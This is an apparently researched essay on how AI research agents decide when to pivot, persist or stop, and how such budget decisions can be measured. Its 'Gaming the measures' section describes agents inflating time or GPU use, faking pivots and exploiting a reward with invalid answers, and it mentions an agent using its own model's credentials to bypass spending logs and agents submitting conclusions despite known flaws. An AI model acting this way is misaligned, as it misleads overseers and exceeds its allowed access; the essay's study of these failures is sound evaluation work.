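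An agent persists too long if it stays with an approach when switching has a better expected result, and it leaves too soon if it switches when staying does. Suppose an agent with four hours left expects to gain one more point from its current approach, while a new approach has a 30% chance of adding six points. The new approach would add 1.8 points on average, so the agent should save its best model and switch. With only ninety minutes left, the new approach's chance might fall to 10%, for an average gain of 0.6 points, while more tuning might still add 0.8, so the agent should stay. The switch with four hours left would still fail 70% of the time, so a failed switch doesn't prove that the agent left too soon.

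One agent can make both errors. The TabPFN agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped six approaches after small tests, then never restarted.

### People and agents on the same contests

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TraceML*, compared how people and agents change direction in Kaggle contests. They collected 4,465 histories of people's public notebooks, each a series of saved versions of the code. The comparison uses 430 human and 207 agent histories from seven contests. The people worked for weeks, while the agents had twelve hours.

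Both agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, but in different scaffolds. Codex edits a single folder of code in a loop and keeps no record of alternative branches. MLEvolve builds a tree of solutions and works on several branches at once. Language models labelled every change between versions. A change counted as a pivot if it replaced the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation scheme.

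| | People | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that were pivots | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Versions that returned to an earlier approach | 9.1% (top group) | 0.2% | 0% |
| Setbacks after which the score recovered | 79% (top group) | 89% | 41% |

Yan and colleagues measured whether pivots helped by scoring each of the three steps after a pivot as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. People averaged +0.089, or about nine more improvements than setbacks per hundred steps. MLEvolve averaged −0.008, so it had about as many setbacks as improvements. Codex gained about as much from a pivot as people did, but it rarely made one.

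Codex spent much of its time on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. In 78% of its ensemble edits, it only changed how much weight each existing model received. When people edited ensembles, their next version was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve if they added or replaced a model, and 5.8 points less likely if they only changed the weights. For Codex, neither kind of edit made any difference to the likelihood of improvement.

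A version counted as a return if it resembled an older version more than the one just before it, and if the code had been clearly different in between. The top group of people made 531 returns in 5,838 eligible versions, and 78% of the returns ended with a higher score than the version they went back to. Codex made one return in 658 versions, and MLEvolve made none in 344. At the top group's rate, Codex would have made about 60 and MLEvolve 31.

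The zero for MLEvolve may partly reflect how the researchers counted returns. They treated each path from the top of the search tree to the end of a branch as a separate history. If MLEvolve went back to an old solution and edited it in a new way, that began a new path, so the move would not count as a return in either path.

Codex regained its previous best score after 89% of its setbacks, more often than the top group of people did. But only 56% of its recoveries reached a new best score, compared with 96% of the top group's. Codex repaired the approach it was using and almost never returned to an earlier one.

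These comparisons rest on ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches. The Codex runs ranged from 3 changes to 1,017. Codex seldom pivoted in the six longest, where between 1.6% and 4.8% of changes were pivots. The four shortest had at most eight changes each, and their rates were 0%, 0%, 57% and 63%. Pooling all the changes gives a rate of 2.8% rather than 9%. Larger models may behave differently, as Opus 5 did in the nanoGPT races when it set a record with a setting it had tuned earlier.

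### Why the human rate is not a target

Yan and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference because the people and the agents worked under different conditions. People had more time and different hardware, could reuse other contestants' public notebooks, and ran experiments that never appeared in their saved versions.

The pivot rate also depends on how finely an agent or a person divides the work. The longest Codex run pivoted in 2.1% of its 1,017 changes, or about 21 times in twelve hours. The median human history has 20 versions, so a 25% pivot rate means about five pivots over several weeks. This Codex run made about four times as many pivots, even though its pivot rate was less than a tenth of the human rate.

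Even a fair comparison would not show how often an agent should pivot. That depends on how many promising alternatives the agent has, how much compute and time each one takes to try, and how much time remains to develop one. MLEvolve pivoted more than twice as often as people but did not benefit from it, so telling an agent to pivot more could easily make it worse.

### What a planning prompt changed

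Yan and colleagues then tested whether instructions could make Codex work more like the people in their data. They wrote a prompt of about a thousand tokens and repeated a shorter reminder every 30 minutes. Among other things, the prompt told Codex to

- start from a small working version and make many small early changes
- test each model on several different splits of the data instead of one
- build a first ensemble within a quarter of the time, and keep adding models to it
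- save every trained model so that it could revisit any of them
- give up on a software installation problem after 30 minutes
- check regularly whether it had spent three or more steps on the same kind of work.

Some of Codex's habits changed a great deal. It re-weighted its ensembles about a fifth as often as before, and its small early edits rose from almost none to more than the top human rate. When told to avoid testing on a single split, it overcorrected and stopped doing so entirely, although top contestants still used one in about a quarter of their versions.

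Codex switched between main activities, such as from preparing data to training, less often with the prompt than before it, even though the prompt included a warning against getting stuck on one kind of work. Its rate fell from 7.1% of steps to 2.2%, while people switched on about 13% to 14% of steps.

Scores rose in five of the seven contests and stayed within the normal variation between repeated runs, about 0.01, in the other two. Two of the gains were very large, from 0.545 to 0.877 and from 0.023 to 0.781, but both started close to what guessing would achieve, and the run that scored 0.023 had made only five changes. In those two contests, the prompt may have rescued a failed run rather than improved a working one. The other three gains were smaller but still well above the normal variation. Each condition had at most two runs per contest.

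To test whether the advice helped or just the interruptions, the researchers also sent reminders without the planning content. They report that these reminders did no better than the ordinary prompt in any contest, but the scores they give are 0.017 to 0.038 better in three contests, so the interruptions may have helped a little. The full prompt improved scores much more in all three.

### Staying too close to the current best

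The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition network, running about a hundred experiments one at a time. The agent kept a change only if it beat the current best design. Otherwise it restored the old code and tried something else.

Whenever a bold idea failed, the agent proposed small, safe changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It returned to bold ideas only after a person intervened. It also never built on a design it had discarded, even during long stretches without progress.

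The agent showed both habits in the last stage of the project. It found a change that raised accuracy by 0.26 points, then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. During this period it wrote plans in its notes to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but followed each one with another small variation. Its sixth idea was a different kind of design, and it failed too.

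Safdar and Saadeldin, who ran the project, blame most of this on the workflow. Keeping only changes that beat the current best is a greedy search, and it gave the agent no way to develop two designs side by side. They point out that after they gave the agent access to research papers and encouraged it to rewrite code, the share of its ideas that involved new code rose from 5% to 76%, with the same model. The share of ideas that worked rose only from 36% to 38%. They attribute the agent's caution after failures to the model, because nothing in the workflow required it. But this was one run by one agent, and they did not try another workflow on the same problem.

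An agent can also get stuck on one way of framing the question. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks based on published science. In a task on battery ageing, the agent found the original paper, which diagnosed a battery by fitting curves to its voltage, and acknowledged that this method worked. The agent decided to simulate the ageing process instead, and the simulation contradicted its hypothesis. It then looked for a new interpretation of the simulation and never went back to fitting curves. When it reviewed its report, it questioned one number but did not reconsider which question it had chosen to study.

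Another agent in the same study was designing a controller and tested 15 combinations of the same six settings, but no other kind of controller. ResearchGym's agents did something similar when they gave different names to nearly identical methods. Agents in BAGEN often recognised late that they were failing.

Fei and colleagues had a judging agent label the failures in all 800 runs. Failures to change the plan, which include endless tuning, giving up early and persisting at a dead end, made up about 3% of the labels. In 82.5% of runs, the agent noticed a serious flaw while reviewing its work and submitted the conclusion anyway, so agents often have the information they need to change course but don't act on it. The 3% figure may be too low, because an agent that never considers an alternative leaves nothing in its log for a judge to find. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in the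 labels for failures to change the plan than in the others.

### Giving up on something that could work

In two other runs from Fei and colleagues, the agents made the opposite mistake. One agent had to restore damaged images and began with a strong existing model. The model took 73 seconds to process one image and then froze, because jobs the agent had killed were still occupying the GPU. The agent first concluded that the model was incompatible with the GPU, but later worked out the cause and noted that the model might now run. Retesting it would have taken a few minutes, but the agent abandoned it and trained a weaker one. The agent's final result was below the best published score.

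The other agent was scored on its average across six physics problems. It was ahead of the published results on four, but a score of −12.1 on a fluid flow problem brought the average down to −2.03. The agent identified this problem as the main weakness, made one more attempt at it, which failed, and concluded that there was too little data to do better. It then used its remaining time to raise its score from 0.38 to 0.79 on a problem where it was already ahead, which added 0.07 to the average. Closing half the gap on the fluid problem would have added about 1.0. Earlier attempts had already raised that problem's score from −56.5, so one failure was weak evidence that no further progress was possible.

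Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to prevent agents from abandoning a direction too soon. In their system, Station, six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick. Because the tasks have no score to improve, Du and Chung worried that agents would drift towards easy questions and persuade themselves that these were important.

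One of Station's two rules for keeping agents on course requires an agent to write a proposal and commit to it for at least 60 ticks, a fifth of the run. During that time, another agent acts as supervisor and refuses almost every request to change direction. If experiments fail, the supervisor tells the agent to fix its code or try another version of the same idea. After 60 ticks, the agent can extend its project or propose a new one.

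Under the second rule, each agent stops every 50 ticks to review its work. GPT-5.5 replaces the agent's usual model for three turns and plays an outside expert, working from a fixed set of questions. For one question, the expert considers whether the agent has been pivoting after a few failures it does not understand, or has been stuck on a hopeless method, and writes it a policy for when to pivot. Another question concerns what Du and Chung call attractor tasks, which absorb effort but rarely lead to a discovery. Their examples are proving in ever more detail that an unpromising method fails, building more and more diagnostic tools, and making small changes to the best existing method. The expert then suggests riskier ideas within the agent's current direction.

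In one run, an agent was studying how a game-playing AI keeps track of walls. According to the review, this revealed little about the actual question, which was whether the AI plans ahead. The agent then instead applied the same analysis to the boxes that the AI has to move.

Du and Chung tested these rules on the game-playing task, using a published paper's findings as the answer key. Station's agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings on average with both rules and 57.9% with neither. Without the rules, agents also stayed with a project for less time, 55.5 ticks instead of 67. The biggest loss was in findings that required an agent to build on its own earlier results. Each condition had only three runs, and because Du and Chung removed both rules together, the test can't show which one helped.

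A sixty-tick commitment rule also keeps agents working on bad ideas for a long time. One of the original authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5.

### Do language models fall for sunk costs?

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tests whether OpenAI's o4-mini does the same, using a classic experiment in which the participant plays a financial executive. The executive chooses one of two company divisions to fund, learns how it performed, and then divides another $20 million between the two. People usually give a failing division the most money when they chose it themselves.

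The model did the opposite, giving a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had made the original choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. It gave a successful division about $14 million in either case. In a second experiment the model advised another executive, and in 500 trials it never supported a plan to reinvest in a failing division. But it also supported only 5.6% of plans to reinvest in a successful one, which makes the result less impressive.

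The results changed when Barkett and colleagues added social pressure. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they put more money into the failing choice in 99.2% of trials. When one copy decided and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%. In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave that division 69% of the money. The executive also owned stock options tied to the division, so the model may have been following the character's financial interests rather than trying to justify past investment.

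According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. The effect may depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

All of these experiments used short business scenarios, whereas a research agent's context may hold hours of its own code and reasoning about one approach and almost nothing about any other. This could keep the agent on that approach even if it never reasons that past effort has to be justified. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that could help separate these explanations. The test presents the same questionable decision as either the model's own or someone else's, and measures how willing the model is to change it. Researchers could apply the test to a half-finished research project. If an agent continued a project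 presented as its own but dropped the same project when told it was a colleague's, the cause would be commitment rather than the contents of its context.

### Forcing a new framing when progress stalls

Chandran, Kim and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built a trigger that detects when an agent has stopped making progress. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, they used agents to improve the company's book recommendations over twelve weeks. One experiment in their more compute-intensive system took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

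1. After each experiment, the scaffold checks how much the best score has risen over the last five.
2. If it has risen by less than 8%, the scaffold sends the history to a second agent, the critic.
3. The critic writes two to five sentences that point to a different kind of solution, without giving any code.
4. The research agent designs its next experiment around this advice. The scaffold deletes the advice once an experiment produces a new best score.

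For example, when the agent's best score was 5.48%, it had to reach about 5.92% within five experiments to avoid the trigger. The score is the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase is among six recommended books. The agent had reached 5.48% by combining existing data about each book in various ways, and its gains were shrinking. The critic wrote that the problem was in the data rather than the model, and suggested describing each book by the other books its buyers had bought. Three experiments later the score was 5.98%, and it eventually reached 6.90%.

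Chandran and colleagues did not run a version without the critic over the same period, so the agent might have found the idea on its own. The critic also used a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.6) than the research agent (Sonnet 4.6), so the improvement may have come from the stronger model, regardless of when the critic ran.

The settings would need to change for other projects. The researchers found that noise set off the trigger when they checked over three experiments, while waiting for eight wasted compute. But if each experiment takes two hours, waiting for five would use up a ten-hour run. The 8% threshold also fails near the top of a scale, since a score of 95% cannot rise by 8%.

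A new direction can be worse than the old one. In Amazon's cheaper system, which sorts books into groups, a person chose the new directions. The quality score was 0.692 when this person switched the system to using only the books' content, and the best score under that approach was 0.633. The person then started using data on customers' behaviour again, alongside the content, and the score rose to 0.735. The switch did little lasting harm because the old approach was still available.

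Amazon's remedy pushes agents to change direction, while Station's stops them from doing so. The difference makes sense given the tasks. Amazon's agent had a score to improve and could always find another small change to test. Station's agents had no score, so they could drop a hard question for an easier one without any sign that they were doing worse.

### A searchable record of abandoned work

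Yan and colleagues think Codex fails to return to abandoned directions because it can't search its own history. They suggest giving agents a way to look up earlier stages of a run, but they have not tested this.

1. When the agent drops an approach, it saves the code, the best score, the conditions of the test and the reason for stopping.
2. When progress stalls, or when something important changes, the agent searches for approaches whose reason for stopping may no longer apply.
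3. It restores the old code and runs a small test under the current conditions.
4. It adds the new result to the record, whether or not the approach worked.

An idea that fails under one set of conditions may work under another. In the image-recognition project, removing a technique that blends pairs of training images raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the first dataset. On a harder dataset, a person told the agent to re-tune its settings for the larger problem. The agent then added the technique back, and accuracy rose by 0.77 points. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the dataset and model size with every finding, so that a change in either automatically triggers a new test.

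The record in the image-recognition log would have supported this, but agents do not always use a written record well. The instructions for Amazon's cheaper system stated that training for 100 passes through the data did not work and that the agent should not try it again. The agent tried it at least six more times, each time reasoning that the circumstances had changed. Chandran and colleagues believe that the record made such repeats less common, but they have no comparison with runs that lacked one. A scaffold might allow useful returns and block pointless ones if it asked the agent to name the condition that had changed and then checked the answer.

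### A fresh agent without the old context

If an agent's own transcript keeps it on one path, a new agent might find another. A handover could go as follows.

1. The scaffold stops the old agent and saves its best result.
2. It gives a new agent the original instructions, the remaining budget and practical facts such as how to run the evaluation.
3. The new agent writes its own plan before it reads what the old agent tried.
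4. It then reads the record of failures and removes anything that has already had a fair test.

Step 3 keeps the old agent's assumptions out of the new plan, and step 4 limits how much work the new agent repeats. The new agent still needs time to understand the task, so a handover makes more sense with days left than with an hour.

Station uses parts of this idea. Its agents last at most 150 ticks, and each successor spends its first 20 ticks without access to the other agents or their shared papers. But a successor can continue its predecessor's line of work and read its private notes, so it may inherit the same assumptions. A different model, GPT-5.5, does the regular reviews, but it still reads the old agent's history. Du and Chung did not test the successors separately, and they tested the reviews only together with the commitment rule.

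The web-search agent BATS offers more direct support. It improved when it started again from scratch, though the extra searches may also explain the gain. A fair test for research agents would split a run into two copies when progress stalls, give both the same remaining budget and saved files, and let only one keep the transcript.

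## Scoring budget decisions apart from final results

An agent can budget badly and still get a good result, because the result also depends on luck, the model's skill and the scaffold. Luck alone makes it hard to detect the effect of a single budgeting decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better stopping rule raises an agent's average score by 1 point, while the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the formula used earlier for seeds, an evaluator needs 392 runs with each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. At ten GPU-hours per run, the test takes 7,840 GPU-hours.

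Differences in skill and scaffold can be much larger than 1 point. A strong model may waste half its time and still beat a weaker one that plans well. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's PostTrainBench score more than doubled with a change of scaffold. Researchers can remove some of these differences by varying only one part of the system. A newer version of *FML-bench* runs six scaffolds on the same model, GPT-5.4, so the model's skill can't explain the gaps between them. One *PrimeScientist* experiment varied only the rule for choosing the next research plan. The average reward was 0.598 with the system's own rule, 0.563 with a greedy rule and 0.546 with random choice. Random choice did best on two tasks, so a test on only a few tasks could easily have ranked the rules in the wrong order.

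Similar scores can also come from very different decisions. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything relevant. In one condition, the agent saw a countdown of its remaining actions. In another, the scaffold made it answer after five consecutive results it judged useless. With a limit of eight actions, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 46.4% of questions correctly with the countdown and 47.4% with the forced answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, small models with the countdown answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, and made about twice as many calls to a broken tool without getting more answers right. With the forced answer, they stopped at the same point as before.

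There are five main ways to grade the decisions directly, and their costs differ enormously.

### Spending records

The simplest method uses only a log of the time, cost and score of each step. From this log, an evaluator can calculate the share of each budget used, the time to the first valid result, and the time and money used after the last improvement. Suppose an agent has ten hours and $20 for tokens. It produces its first valid result after three hours, reaches its best score after six, and submits after nine, having spent $5. It has used 90% of its time and 25% of its token budget, and a third of its working time came after its last improvement.

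Such a log is easy to collect if all spending passes through one system. On RSIGym, Meng and colleagues have each service check the agent's balance before accepting a call and record the cost afterwards. The agent can see the cost of every call and the running cost of a training job, so a lack of information can't explain overspending. But the log misses anything that bypasses the system, such as the answers Claude Opus 5 obtained with its own model's credentials.

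Comparing logs across budgets can show whether an agent adapts to its limits. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 5 searched a laboratory plate for the best condition by choosing which samples to measure. The researchers had already measured every sample, so they could look up the result of any choice. The agent typically found the best condition at around its seventh measurement. In the one campaign with a budget of 28, it measured the plate exhaustively instead of finding the best condition quickly.

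Spending records don't show what else the agent could have done, so they can make reasonable spending look like waste. Even a sensible agent will usually spend some of its budget after its last improvement. If an agent makes ten independent attempts with equal budgets, each equally likely to be the best, an average of 4.5 attempts, or 45% of the total budget, come after the best one. The agent had no way of knowing when to stop, yet that 45% produced no improvement.

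### Comparing decisions with human practice

An evaluator can also label each decision in a run and compare how often the agent and skilled people make each kind, as TraceML does for pivots and returns. The comparison subtracts one group's rate from the other's. It requires detailed histories of people and agents working on the same tasks, and a reliable way to label their decisions.

A gap is not necessarily a fault, as the pivot rates showed. The result also depends on how detailed the labels are. Yan and colleagues point out that a checklist that covered only whether an agent builds ensembles would rank Codex above the top people, even though its ensemble edits did not improve its scores.

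Labels can instead come from what happened after a decision. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, searched logs of finished runs for two kinds of decision. In one, two attempts at the same task took different directions and only one succeeded. In the other, an agent's first direction failed and a later one worked. The researchers hid everything after the decision and asked 14 models which direction was better. Their benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions, including 112 from machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench and a related collection.

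A model got credit only if it chose correctly with the two options shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models' average accuracy was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible in the log, but only 21.0% when finding out which direction was right took substantial further work. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference to their accuracy.

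Comparing one successful attempt with one failed attempt gives weak evidence about a decision, because the two also differ in everything that happened afterward. Pan and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose labels several judge models confirmed after reading the full record. Only 10.8% of the candidates passed this and the other checks, so the remaining decisions are probably clearer than most. The benchmark also gives the model both options, while an agent during a run has to think of the alternative itself.

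### Replayed estimates

An agent deciding whether to continue a task needs to know how much more budget the task will require. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) replayed finished runs to test how well agents estimate this.

1. The agent works on a task with no budget limit while the researchers log the cost of each turn.
2. For every turn except the last, they show the same model the log up to that point and what it has used so far.
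3. The model estimates a range for the remaining cost, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the task can't succeed within a stated budget.
4. The researchers compare the answer with what actually happened.

They ask afterwards because an estimate made during the run would itself use tokens and change the cost. If the run succeeded, its true remaining cost was R and the model's range was L to H, the score is

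- max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if R is between L and H
- 0 if R is outside the range or the model answered "impossible".

Suppose a run will use 1,000 more tokens and the model predicts a range of 800 to 1,200. The range contains the true value and is 400 wide, so the score is 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. A range of 900 to 1,100 would score 0.8. A range of 1,050 to 1,150 would score 0 because it misses the true value, and a range of 500 to 1,500 would also score 0 because its width equals the true value. For failed runs, Lin and colleagues measure whether the model answers "impossible" and how early it does so.

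The paper tests five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require web-style searches, software repairs, and a simulated business with limits on money, time and storage. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating. The reported correlation is about 0.35, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this refers to the ranges or the predictions of success. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true cost, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

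In every combination of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. The agents in AgentTime overestimated duration, so a correction for one kind of budget may not work for another. The models also predicted failure late. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

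Late warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 100 runs use the same number of tokens each, 50 of them fail, and stopping early saves half of the tokens used in the failed runs. About three successes would be lost, but the saved tokens would be enough for 25 more runs, which is a good trade for anyone with more tasks to attempt.

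None of the four environments involves machine-learning research. Most of the search runs took fewer than four turns, while a research agent may need to predict the cost of a ten-hour training job it has not yet designed. It is also unclear how much judgement some of the estimates required. In the business simulation, the models often predicted storage use better than simple extrapolation from past spending did, but extrapolation often predicted cost just as well.

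A larger problem is that an agent may not act on its own estimates. When Zhang and colleagues recorded agents' judgements, the agents called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest. These agents would have scored nearly full marks on a test of their judgement alone.

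### Forked runs and regret

The most direct way to grade a decision is to find out what would have happened otherwise. The evaluator copies a run at a decision point, continues it several times under each option with the same remaining budget, and averages the results. The agent's regret is

average result of the best option − average result of the option the agent chose

Suppose an agent has four hours left and a model that scores 50% (the numbers are invented). It can keep tuning, switch to reinforcement learning or submit immediately, and it decides to tune. The evaluator then runs eight copies of the agent from that point, four that keep tuning and four that switch to reinforcement learning.

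| Option | Results of the copies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tuning | 51, 52, 51, 52 | 51.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50, 57, 50, 59 | 54 |
| Submit immediately | 50 | 50 |

The agent's regret is 54 − 51.5 = 2.5 points. With only one copy per option, tuning would have looked better half the time, because reinforcement learning fails half the time and leaves the agent with its saved model.

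Even four copies are too few to tell reliably which option is better. The standard error of the 2.5-point difference is about 2.4 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take more than 20 copies of each option. Noise also inflates measured regret, because the evaluator treats the option with the highest average as the best. With this much noise, an agent choosing between two equally good options would appear to have almost one point of regret on average. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the copies to identify the best option and the other half to measure its advantage.

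The eight continuations in the example take 32 GPU-hours. One such fork on each of PostTrainBench's 28 tasks would take 896 GPU-hours, compared with at most 280 for the original runs. Examining several decisions per run takes more compute. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which uses forks to train tool-using agents, allows up to ten decision points with three options each. The original run already covers one option at each point, so the total is at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 completed runs. If the forks were spread evenly over a ten-hour run, the 20 extra continuations would take about 100 GPU-hours, with only one copy per option.

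Forks are already practical where each step takes little compute. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried every type of action available at 1,036 decision points in a simulated set of everyday software tools, which required 3,115 continuations. They ran each option only once, but they also prove that single results can lead a system to prefer the wrong option. For example, an option that is 1 point better than the alternative three times in four and 9 points worse otherwise wins most single comparisons but is 1.5 points worse on average.

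Zhang and colleagues used a fork to check whether their agents were right to keep searching. After five useless results, three small models answered correctly 15% to 17% of the time when the researchers made them answer immediately, and at most 7% of the time when they continued. The regret of continuing was therefore at least 8 percentage points.

Copying a research run is harder because the copies need the same files, conversation, remaining budget and apparent time, and any training job in progress has to resume from the same state. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares matched branches of coding runs, saves the files and the conversation but not running processes. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only coding tasks that passed a check for consistent results over three reruns. Machine-learning jobs would often fail a strict version of this check because GPU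 calculations are not perfectly repeatable.

Regret also depends on how well the agent would have used each option. The TabPFN agent's regret for giving up early might be close to zero, because it would probably have wasted the extra time. An evaluator could have a stronger agent continue every copy, but this may change which option is best. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026), a study of vehicles that recharge sensor networks, ranked the options at 32 decision points under two ways of continuing. The rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.007.

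Finally, averaging over copies of a run removes luck in how the run continues, but not luck in the task itself. A searcher following Weitzman's rule can end up opening a box that had a four in five chance of being empty. If the box is empty, it is empty in every copy, so the searcher has regret for a sensible choice. Similarly, reinforcement learning may not work on one task, and the agent could not have known. Evaluators should therefore average regret over many tasks and compare it with the regret of another decision rule, rather than judge an agent on a single fork.

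A trained predictor might provide some of the same information with less compute. In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026), a research agent chooses after each investigation whether to start another, and which one, or submit. A language model called a critic reads the same summary as the agent and predicts how much further the best score will rise. A prediction near zero suggests the agent should stop. However, the critic predicts what this agent would achieve rather than what is possible, and it doesn't compare the agent's options.

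### Simulated research with a known answer

In a simulation, the evaluator can test many strategies on the same problem and knows facts that the agent has to discover. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, October 2026) simulates experiments that are slow and irreversible. The agent manages four greenhouse compartments for a year. Each crop takes 180 days, so the agent has time for only about two rounds. It chooses settings such as temperature and lighting for each crop, without knowing the exact properties of the plants or the building. At the end it recommends one set of settings, and a hidden evaluator calculates the profit per square metre in weather the agent has not seen.

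Ding and Feng compared three low-cost language models with Bayesian optimisation, a numerical method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the most promising next trial. The table shows average profits in euros per square metre on 48 sites. Agents could read sensors while the crops grew in one version, but saw only final totals in the other.

| Method | Before any experiments | With sensor readings | Final totals only |
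|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 | 34.34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 | 30.38 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 | 29.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 | 28.31 |

In this comparison, Bayesian optimisation had two advantages that the language models lacked. It started from a standard grower's setting worth 29.34, and it used a statistical model tuned on other simulated sites. In a pilot, a plain version without these advantages scored 7.30 below the standard setting after a year of experiments. The language models gained between 1.27 and 2.65 from their starting points, compared with 4.28 for the tuned optimiser, so their worse starting points explain only part of the gap.

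Because this is a simulation, Ding and Feng could also search for better settings with far more trials than any agent had. On eight sites, the best settings they found earned 7.56 more than the standard settings. Regret relative to these best-found settings was 2.73 for Bayesian optimisation and between 8.26 and 12.69 for the language models. The true best settings may be better, which would raise every regret figure by the same amount.

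Ding and Feng had each language model plan its first crops once, then split the run into one copy with sensor readings and one without. The readings improved no method's result. In 94% to 100% of the runs with readings, the language models planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so the readings could not influence the next planting. Bayesian optimisation did plant some crops mid-season, but it gained nothing from the readings either. The readings may have had little value for decisions in this task, in which case ignoring them was harmless, even though it looks like poor scheduling.

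The other test applied different recommendation methods to the evidence that an agent had collected. None did significantly better than the agent's own recommendation. Even the optimiser's method raised the average profit by at most 1.67 when applied to a language model's evidence. The language models therefore seem to have fallen behind mainly because of where they started and which experiments they chose, rather than how they interpreted the results.

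The size of the gap depends on the simulation. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchanged with neighbouring rooms, one of the three models slightly overtook the optimiser. The comparison is also useful only if the optimiser works properly. Ding and Feng had to rerun part of the study after finding that the software had passed data to the optimiser in the wrong order, and fixing this raised its average from 31.10 to 33.62.

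Another simulation shows that agents can fail even when their budget is large enough. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents run experiments to find which variables influence an outcome and by how much. On the smallest budget, a fixed program identified exactly the right variables in 82.0% of cases, while agents did so in 9.7%. With 125 times that budget, the agents reached 72.9%, still below the program's result on the smallest budget, and their median number of controlled experiments rose only from 4 to 14.

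In *CrashGym* (2026), agents can run experiments before choosing between two responses to a simulated market crash. The value of experimentation is how much this lowers their average regret. It is close to the value of information, which is how much a perfect decision-maker would benefit from the experiments, but it measures how much the agent actually benefits.

A table of real results can serve a similar purpose to a simulation, which can't reproduce everything that matters in machine learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. In one test, a model chose three of 16 proposed changes, and its regret was the improvement it lost by missing the best one. Giving the model records of earlier experiments in the same setting reduced this regret by an average of 58.2%. An evaluator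 can reuse the table with almost no compute, but the original experiments took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. An evaluator also can't use the table to score an idea that nobody has run.

### Gaming the measures

An agent that knows how evaluators will score it may improve the score without making better decisions. The share of a budget used is the easiest measure to game. GPT-6 Astra's sleep commands in AgentTime would count as time used, and an agent could raise its GPU use by running a pointless job. An agent can also reduce its measured spending after the last improvement by holding back part of an early gain until the final hour.

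Agents can also easily fake pivots. An agent told to pivot more could replace its model for one short job and then switch back, and a labeller might count both changes. Evaluators can make faking harder by also measuring what follows each pivot, but then they are partly measuring results again.

Scoring estimates on replayed runs can reward a model for giving the same answer every time. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning alone, it learned either to always answer "impossible" or to exploit the reward with answers in an invalid format. They avoided this by first training it on correct examples and by rewarding a precise range up to nine times as much as a correct "impossible". Replaying a finished run does prevent an agent from making its forecast come true by stopping when it has used the predicted amount, which it could do in a live run.

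Forks and simulations are harder to fool because the evaluator observes the results of each choice. But an agent can still overfit a visible validation score or learn the quirks of one simulator. Low regret can also come from options that are all equally bad. Evaluators should use hidden tests for the final grades and report the options' average results alongside regret.

### Do the measures predict results on new tasks?

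A process measure is most useful if agents that do well on it also get better results elsewhere. The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. Across 11 models, scores on Taste-Bench had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The correlation fell to 0.37 when Pan and colleagues used only Taste-Bench's engineering questions, which should be the most relevant.

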